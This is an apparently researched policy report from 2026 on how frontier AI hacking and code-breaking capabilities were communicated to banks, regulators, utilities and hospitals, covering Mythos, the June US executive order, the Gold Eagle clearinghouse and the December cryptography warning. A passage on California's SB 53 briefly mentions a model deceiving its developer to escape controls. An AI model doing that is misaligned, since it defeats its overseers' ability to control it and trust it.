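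The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. The group includes the heads of the UK's eight largest banks and officials from the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. After its meeting on April 22, the group called the financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The next day, Davidson (2026) reported in *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* that the Bank and the trade body UK Finance had told firms to use AI to strengthen their defenses. "Prepared" was a generous judgment, because the group included the banks it was judging, and those banks had not yet been able to test their systems with the model.

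The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the UK Treasury were more cautious in a joint statement in May. They judged that frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled human, and warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed. They told boards to learn about the risk and firms to prepare for many urgent repairs, including to suppliers' software. But they said they did not intend to set new expectations, so a firm that already met the rules had no new deadline.

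### Banks without access

UK banks could not easily follow Washington's advice to test their systems with Mythos. On April 16, Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). On May 29 they still did not have it. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to provide it, but that access had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026).

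Bailey argued that no country could protect only its own banks, because banks everywhere are closely connected. If hackers stopped a British bank from making payments, for instance, American banks waiting for its money would be affected too. Some security experts told Reuters that fears about the model were overstated. Even if they were right, only banks with access to the model could check the danger to their own systems, so the rest had to rely on other people's opinions.

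At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defenses, according to *AI and Cyber Risk* (CMS, 2026). That helped regulators understand the danger but did not let banks scan their own code. The June shutdown of Anthropic's newest models under a US order made the dependence on Washington clearer. UK regulators sharpened their warnings about AI after that disruption, according to *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026).

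Eurozone banks were in a similar position. In April, senior European banking and regulatory sources told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution with access to Mythos. In July, access limits still excluded eurozone banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

### The euro area's written orders

European supervisors were calmer at first. Several told Reuters in April that they were not overly concerned, although the European Central Bank (ECB) was already asking banks how prepared they were. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said Mythos was not causing panic at the bank, while the head of Barclays, a British bank, called it a serious threat to the global banking system.

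The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" by June (ESRB, 2026). It adopted a formal warning on June 25 and published it on July 7.

ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains why faster patching can be dangerous for a bank. Banks test each patch before installing it because a faulty one can interrupt payments. Too many urgent patches at once could force them to choose between leaving flaws open and testing less. Suppose a bank can test 20 critical patches a month and 60 arrive. It can leave 40 flaws open until later, or install some patches without proper testing and risk an outage. An AI tool that finds more flaws would not solve this unless the bank could also test and install more patches.

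On the same day, the ECB's supervisory chair, Claudia Buch, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks under ECB supervision. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), required each bank to submit an action plan by October 31, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Banks were to start with internet-facing systems, patch faster, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Longer-term work included replacing outdated technology and rehearsing recovery from attacks. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley.

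Buch gave banks some time for this work by postponing an annual IT questionnaire from September to the following February, and she offered to consider changes to inspections. Supervisors can shorten adaptation time this way because the staff who answer questionnaires are often needed for repairs.

The October 31 deadline was still late compared with the spread of the capability, coming 11 weeks after Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3. It covered only the plans, and the repairs would take longer.

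The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it covered, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The review came out less than three weeks after the plans were due, so it provides little evidence of whether they will work.

### Singapore and Australia

National cyber agencies in Asia and the Pacific, which do not supervise banks, also issued warnings. Buch's letter refers banks to an advisory on frontier AI from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and to similar guidance from the Australian government.

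### What made the second warning faster

Bessent and Powell could act before banks reported crimes because one company had tested one model and briefed the government. They also needed to reach only a few people, many of whom happened to be in town. There was no single announcement about deepfake tools that could have prompted such a meeting.

The bankers still heard no earlier than the public. Even a week's notice during Anthropic's six weeks of internal use would have let banks arrange extra staff to test patches. JPMorganChase may have had more time because it was a Glasswing partner.

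The Treasury meeting was also less specific than the slower FinCEN alert, which listed nine signs that a clerk could use to check a passport photo the same morning. The meeting gave bank heads only a general warning and advice to test for the danger. The lack of detail mattered less to banks that soon had Mythos and could look for particular flaws, but foreign banks and most community banks and credit unions did not have that help.

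The reported guest list also did not include the technology suppliers that banks depend on for patches, although some of them were Glasswing partners. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

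## The June 2026 US order: early government access and a vulnerability clearinghouse

The Treasury improvised its April 2026 meeting with bank heads in response to a single model. Eight weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for two standing arrangements. Developers can give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury collects reports of software flaws and helps get them patched. Both arrangements cover only cybersecurity, so the order would not apply to a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

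### How a model becomes "covered"

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The benchmark sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

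Developers then have three voluntary options. They can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license for new models.

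The 30 days of government access come before the partners get the model, which may be well before the public release. If a developer finishes a model on March 1, government testers could have sole access until March 31. A maker of pump controllers might then receive the model as a partner and start looking for flaws in its own code. The order sets no minimum time between partner access and public release, so the pump maker's head start could be months or a single day.

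### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. The final text does not explain the change, but there is a reasonable case for each figure.

Thirty days leaves little time to test for anything new, since AISI needed five months to build its hardest simulated network. In a month, testers could run their existing tests and perhaps adapt one to a particular pump controller. In three months, they could also help manufacturers fix the problems they found.

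But a longer period keeps the model away from other defenders. A rival company that has promised the government nothing might release a comparable model four months after the first one is finished. The partners would then have about one month to find and fix flaws before the rival's release if the government takes 90 days, and about three months if it takes 30. The developer also loses sales while it waits, and because the scheme is voluntary, a company that finds the wait too costly can stay out.

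Thirty days therefore seems the better choice, provided that partners get the model promptly afterward. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also offer the government a week of exclusive access and then let partners start work alongside the government.

### Where each path reaches an operator

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that the arrangements for models and for software flaws are separate. The clearinghouse had a 30-day deadline, and the framework for models had 60 days. The table shows each path to a waterworks that is not a trusted partner.

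| Step | An unreleased model | A software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The developer asks the government about it | Someone who found the flaw reports it |
| Who judges | The NSA director, using secret tests | The clearinghouse |
| Who acts next | Government testers, then trusted partners | The software's maker, who writes a patch |
| When the waterworks hears | At the announcement or release | When the patch or a public notice appears |

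Government tests of a model could produce a very good capability warning, but the order does not require anyone to send it to operators. The clearinghouse does send operators information, but only about particular products. A waterworks that receives a patch for one pump controller does not learn from it that a new model can attack many others. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse that would have handled reports of the capabilities themselves.

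The same agencies help run both arrangements, so they could connect the two. Testers who spend a month with a new model will probably find flaws in common software, and could report these to the clearinghouse before the partners start. The order leaves this to their discretion. The NSA has a reason to keep some discoveries to itself, because it also spies on foreign computer networks and sometimes relies on unpatched flaws to do so.

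### How voluntary the scheme is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the restrictions made the framework voluntary in name only, because every other developer saw what might happen if it refused a request.

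The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 supports that argument. OpenAI told the government in advance what the model could do and how the company planned to release it. On June 26, at the government's request, it launched the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. These steps closely resembled the procedure in the order, although the government had not yet finished the framework.

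The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, accepts that another government might also have acted against Anthropic's models. It mainly objects that officials can use this power in secret and without authority from Congress.

Pressure on developers could help or hurt defenders. A company that fears a shutdown is more likely to show officials a dangerous model early, but it may also become less frank about worrying test results if they could trigger restrictions under criteria it cannot read.

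### A framework that nobody has published

The White House said it finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Officials met with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The White House announced no agreements afterward. Politico, cited by Campus Technology, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to continue A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product) without government interference, and the White House agreed.

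The framework reportedly excludes open models. A practical argument for excluding them is that anyone can test an open-weight model after release, and the leading ones come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to give the NSA an early copy. But Meta and Nvidia also release open models, and a warning about those can give defenders a head start only in the weeks before release. A month of government access is arguably worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw a closed model after release.

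On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to publish a framework and to answer their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also feared that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers toward Chinese ones.

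The 30 days ended in early September. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. By early December, there was no sign of a public answer to the senators. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that another letter, from Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, called for mandatory federal standards and independent testing.

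As of early December, neither the government nor any developer appeared to have named a model that had gone through the finished framework, though some probably had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, about a month after the White House completed the framework. If the NSA tested Astra and designated it as covered, a hospital would have no way of knowing.

Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such limit would affect defenders outside the US. Britain's December advice, for example, relied on AISI's tests of OpenAI's models.

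### Choosing the trusted partners

The order states the purpose of early access but gives no criteria for who should get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that selection does not depend on an internal process that outsiders cannot examine.

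Published criteria would help a company such as the pump maker apply. Useful criteria might include how many essential services run its software, whether it can keep the model secure, and whether it has enough engineers to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic used a version of the first criterion when it expanded Glasswing in June. Engineering capacity deserves at least as much weight, because Glasswing found flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them.

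The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. If this extra step used up part of the 30 days, testers would have less time for the model itself. Reviewing the benchmark between models would avoid most of that delay.

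### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The clearinghouse opened on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described it as a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the flaws they found and avoid duplicating work. The article listed developers of open-source AI models as participants, while the White House (2026) mentioned open-source software partners. The difference matters because a volunteer who maintains a video library could repair a flaw in that library, but a company that publishes a model usually could not.

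Reports enter through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center. Software checks whether each reported flaw is real, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. The center's analysts can then take a report to the product's maker. A team of government and industry engineers also helps set priorities and make repairs, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anyone can submit a report, and operators can see flaws and fixes once they are public, as Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) explains.

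At the launch, officials were still building a system to send details of flaws to the people affected without leaking them. That is the hardest part for a product like the pump controller. A waterworks may be unable to install a patch for months, so it would benefit from a private notice to disconnect the controller before attackers learn of the flaw.

#### What it has produced

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers, and no later count of reports or patches seems to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has sped up repairs. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that without a baseline, "nobody will ever know if this helped". Anthropic's dashboard gives running totals of reports and known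 patches, and Gold Eagle could publish the same totals without describing any unpatched flaws.

Before the launch, CyberScoop's commentary *Found fast, fixed slow* warned that the clearinghouse could discover more problems than it solved, and Glasswing's figures justify the concern. Moussouris doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had money for enough analysts. If reports waited there for weeks, defenders would lose the time the reports were meant to save.

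#### Whether the government should run it

Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding security firm Corridor, thinks private groups already do this work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software firm Chainguard have each started a project to coordinate repairs. Stamos would restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead of building something new. Several experts also objected to the Treasury's leading role, because software maintainers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for decades and hardly know the Treasury.

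The strongest argument for a government clearinghouse is that it can combine reports of flaws with intelligence about attackers. Two flaws may look equally serious to a software maker, while officials know that a hostile country is attacking the kind of product that one of them affects. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government has an important job in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. His company runs one of the private projects, which makes his support for a public role somewhat more credible.

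*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, says Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing ways of reporting flaws or attacks. Most researchers will probably still report flaws directly to a product's maker, which is usually quickest. The clearinghouse is more useful when a flaw affects many products or when nobody maintains the software anymore.

#### Legal worries and leaks

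A database of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to attackers. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot", since one break-in could replace a thousand separate searches. Gold Eagle can reduce the damage from a leak by deleting details once a patch is out, but it has to hold them until then.

Reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The 2015 information-sharing law offers protection against both, and a White House official told reporters that without it the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley Rein suggests that contracts between the government and participants could provide some protection if the law lapses again, but they would not stop a bank's customers from suing.

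### Laws that compel reporting

The order lets developers decide whether to come forward, whereas California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to submit reports, some of them before any harm occurs.

| Law | Notice required before harm | Who receives it | Whether they can pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries at release and during internal use | The public gets the first, the state's Office of Emergency Services the second | The office can send incident reports to other public bodies |
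| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The office has no duty to warn operators |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice of very large models, and a risk report by release | The EU's AI Office | Confidentiality rules limit sharing |

The closest thing to an early warning in California's law is the summary of internal use that large developers normally send every three months. These summaries deal with dangers such as a model evading its developer's control, so a developer could describe those dangers fully without mentioning that the model can attack pump controllers. The summary it publishes at release would be more likely to cover hacking, but everyone can read it by then.

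Most incident reports come after harm. California allows developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. California also requires a report when nobody has been hurt if a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Such a report would provide useful information about the model's behavior, but a hospital would need to know much more before it could act.

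The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or of the developer learning that it will. The notice can come before release, but it covers the model's size and not what it can do. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it is released. Because the report covers tests for dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons, it is the closest thing to a compulsory capability warning in any of these laws.

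The EU's duty to report serious incidents is less certain. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. A company could therefore dispute whether it has to report an incident that involves only its model.

None of these laws requires the recipient to warn a water utility or a hospital. New York's choice of recipient, the Department of Financial Services, could still benefit banks, because it already supervises many of them and sent them detailed advice on deepfakes in 2024. California's Office of Emergency Services is well placed to reach utilities and hospitals, because it works with them during earthquakes and fires. To warn them, it would need a report on what the model can do to others and permission to share a short version.

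## The December 2026 warning about cryptography

On December 2, 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Neither company nor the government named the affected algorithms (the mathematical procedures that encrypt data and check signatures). Organizations that rely on those algorithms therefore had to start a slow and expensive replacement without knowing exactly what was weak.

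### What migration involves

Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and the systems that run power grids. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the right key, and a digital signature proves who sent a message or wrote a program. Many of these methods are safe only because an attacker would take too long to solve the mathematical problems behind them. Nobody has proved that these problems are that hard, so a new mathematical idea can weaken a method even if every product uses it correctly.

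Post-quantum cryptography is a set of newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, which could quickly solve some of the mathematical problems that older cryptography relies on. No quantum computer powerful enough to do this exists yet. NIST has published post-quantum standards that run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics.

Migration means replacing the older algorithms with these newer ones wherever they are used. A large web company can do much of this with software updates, although both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Migration is harder for a waterworks whose pump controllers accept only updates signed by the manufacturer. If a chip that can't be reprogrammed checks those signatures, the waterworks has to buy new controllers. It first has to find out which of its machines have such chips, and often only the suppliers know.

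Governments were already planning for the move to post-quantum cryptography to take years. In June, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directed federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems by the same date.

Some secrets need protection sooner because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, a tactic that the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital uses an older algorithm to encrypt the patient records it sends until 2030, and the records must stay private for 20 years. Anyone who copied them and learns to break the algorithm before 2050 could read records that are still sensitive, even if the hospital migrated to a newer algorithm in 2030.

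### Who knew, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the US government, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They are withholding the exact dates. In The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, unnamed sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. If the NSA made that request because of the discovery, the government knew at least a month before the public did.

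*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC heard from its US partner through classified channels. In April, by contrast, the governor of the Bank of England apparently learned about Mythos from the news. At least one company outside the AI industry also got a private briefing. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not share all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

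On December 2, the NSA publicly urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their migration. In a joint statement the same day with CISA and the White House's cyber office, it said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. That night, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

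Many people thought the NSA's warning was about research that Anthropic had published on November 30. That research examined the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards and described a theoretical attack with no practical consequences for current systems. On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the government's warning concerned a different discovery, which affected algorithms "currently in use". He called the discovery new and valid. The companies confirmed on December 5 that the warning and Anthropic's research were unrelated.

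### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, which gave operators moving to those standards some assurance that they would be safer. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

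OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that outsiders also can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. A discovery might only cast doubt on the assumptions behind an algorithm, or it might let someone break the algorithm completely.

The most informative part of the statement was the companies' plan for their own systems. They had expected to migrate them over several years, but now intend to finish by the end of June 2027, just under seven months after the statement, with critical systems done earlier. Other organizations can take this as a sign that the companies, which know the details, consider the danger real but don't expect it within days.

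Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which makes it more likely that a third developer, possibly in another country, will find them too. Nobody knows whether the open-weight lag measured for hacking also applies to advanced mathematics.

### Acting without knowing the algorithm

An operator can start most of the work anyway. Hurst (2026) argues in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that people can tell what to do without knowing which algorithms are weak, because they already had to replace the older ones.

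A hospital could begin by listing every system that uses public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets and check signatures. The NSA recommended such an inventory, among other steps (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For each system, the hospital would record the algorithm, the supplier, and whether an update could change the algorithm. It could then move its websites to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, with approved settings. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also advised organizations to find out their cloud provider's plans. Many small organizations will get most of their protection from updates that others write.

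Equipment that nobody can update needs a separate plan and probably a separate budget. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA suggested larger versions of some established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that can't move yet. The hospital should also buy only equipment whose algorithms it can change later. From January 1, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and a hospital could put the same condition in its contracts.

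The hospital still can't convert its most exposed systems first unless it knows which algorithm is weak. Suppose it has 600 devices that use one older algorithm and 400 that use another, and can convert 200 a year. If it knew that only the second algorithm was weak, it could convert all the weak devices in two years. If it had to guess the order, some of them might remain for five years. For now, it can rank systems by how long their data must stay secret and how much damage a forged signature would do.

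### Why HAWK could be public

A case from July shows when full disclosure works well. HAWK was a method for post-quantum digital signatures that NIST was considering as a standard. It had survived two years of expert review, but no products used it. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

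The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving 128 bits of strength would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They could check the result themselves, because the attack could break a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the code and check that it recovered keys and forged signatures.

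The table compares HAWK with the two discoveries that became public later in the year.

| | HAWK | NIST's post-quantum standards | Older cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public notice | July 28 | November 30 | December 2 |
| Already in use | No | Yes, and spreading | Yes, widely |
| What became public | The attack | Theoretical research | The existence of weaknesses |
| What followed | Withdrawal | NIST kept the standards | Calls for faster migration |

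Publishing the attack on HAWK helped designers without giving criminals anything to break into. If someone published a working attack on an algorithm that banks and hospitals already use, it would help criminals the same day, but the banks and hospitals would need years to replace the algorithm. Anthropic's 90-day deadline for software flaws depends on someone being able to write a patch in that time. No such deadline would work here, so the companies were right to withhold their methods.

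Whether to publish an attack depends on how practical it is as well as how widely its target is used. Anthropic published its November research even though the standards were already in use, because it had found no practical way to break them. It first showed the results to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

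Timing is another reason to publish such research. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in July, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. NIST might have to drop a candidate algorithm if a weakness is found now, but finding the same weakness in 2035 could force everyone to migrate again.

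### Bitcoin and official assurances

The December warning alarmed investors, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures to authorize payments, fell sharply. Hours after the government's announcement, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets untouched for nearly 17 years to safer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Google and Mozilla responded more usefully by speeding up their migrations.

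Whitehouse said the public "should not worry about their bank account security". He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he noted that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic. The prime minister's office said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

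These assurances were hard to reconcile with the NSA's language. The NSA had told operators to act immediately and described a "significant threat", while the NCSC left its 2030 timetable unchanged. The difference makes more sense given their audiences. Military networks hold secrets that foreign spies are collecting now, and their equipment may stay in service for decades. A shop with a website has less to lose, and its software supplier will probably update the site. But a hospital or an electricity company falls in between, and officials gave it little help in deciding how urgently to act.

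### The argument over partial disclosure

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, makes the most detailed case against how officials handled the warning. He worries that frightened organizations will rush their migrations, which costs more and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the experts who could have explained the danger had promised to keep quiet. On December 3, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian took that research to mean the published papers, so for two more days NIST's assurance did not clearly cover the secret findings.

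People speculated about what the warning left out, and many defenders ended up relying on a guess that attackers could also read. Prince told people not to underestimate the news and named broad families of algorithms they should assume were affected. He then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines, as *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to infer from the official wording which algorithms were weak. Hurst read the same list and was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already recommended similar choices.

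Supporters of the official approach can reasonably reply that naming an algorithm would tell every capable research group where to look, and that knowing a problem has a solution makes it much easier to find one. They can also point out that the recommended remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

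Both replies justify keeping the methods secret, but not leaving operators to guess how urgent the work is. Officials could have said from the start that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's published research and that it left the new standards intact. They could also have given ordinary organizations a target date. Soghoian suggests briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, and having NIST speak for the government, because many specialists distrust the NSA. A few trusted outsiders could have confirmed how serious the problem was without describing it.

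### Who hears about the next discovery

The NSA is now considering tighter control over this kind of research. Under the proposals Reuters described, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking, which he called a huge national security issue. But he and Anthropic also defend the research. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

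Seeing the findings first would let the NSA protect military networks before an attack became public, but the agency may prefer to keep some weaknesses to itself, as it may with software flaws. A rule that gave CISA and NIST the findings at the same time would reduce that risk. So would a deadline for telling civilian operators that they need to replace their cryptography, even if the details stayed secret for years.

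## Defenders with few resources: small utilities, rural hospitals and local governments

Many small utilities, rural hospitals, community banks and town governments have no one to follow the December advice to list every system that uses public-key cryptography. Some never receive a warning, because they don't belong to the center that would pass it on.

### How few belong to a sharing center

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). WaterISAC had just over 600 members in July 2024, and more than 70% of them were utilities, or about 1% of the country's water systems (WaterISAC, 2024). But its members served about 231 million people, nearly 70% of the population. A warning sent through WaterISAC could therefore help protect most Americans' water, even though it would not reach almost all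 of the utilities.

WaterISAC also works with the National Rural Water Association to serve 20,000 of the smallest utilities (Starks, 2026, *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*). It is unclear how many of them read its alerts. WaterISAC's *About Us* page gives a total of about 3,800 professionals, including staff of agencies and companies, so most of the 20,000 utilities presumably depend on the association to forward the alerts.

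Comparable counts for rural hospitals and community banks are hard to find. Public hospitals can join the center for state and local governments, which has lost most of its members since 2025.

### Why a warning stops at the inbox

Price is a small part of the problem for water utilities. WaterISAC dues start at $125 a year, according to its *FAQS*, and members of the rural association that serve fewer than 10,000 people have until the end of 2026 to apply for a free first year.

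Staff are much scarcer. Hill (2026), who manages the utility in Russellville, Alabama, told Congress that his 26 employees run a drinking water plant and a wastewater plant with no in-house engineers or lawyers. Volunteers from DEF CON Franklin, a project that sends security experts to small utilities, met a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Jake Braun, who leads the project, told Cybersecurity Dive that it could send such a utility alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

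Tom Dobbins, WaterISAC's director, told Starks that hackers mainly get into utilities' systems through programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. Many were built before people worried about cyberattacks, and utilities have little reason to replace them while they still work. Outside contractors, known as integrators, may keep a remote connection to the equipment, which an attacker can also use. Some contractors leave without recording what they installed, so a utility may not know whether it has the controller that a warning describes.

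Attackers exploited these weaknesses in 2026. In the last week of July, they targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Officials suspect Iran, although President Trump has disputed this.

No regulator can order small utilities to prepare the way the European Central Bank ordered banks to. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement in October 2023 after a legal challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*.

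### The Multi-State ISAC after its federal funding

Until 2025, local governments had free access to a center with a much wider reach, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which monitored members' networks, blocked connections to malicious websites, helped after attacks and sent alerts. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half the center's budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government said the center duplicated other federal programs.

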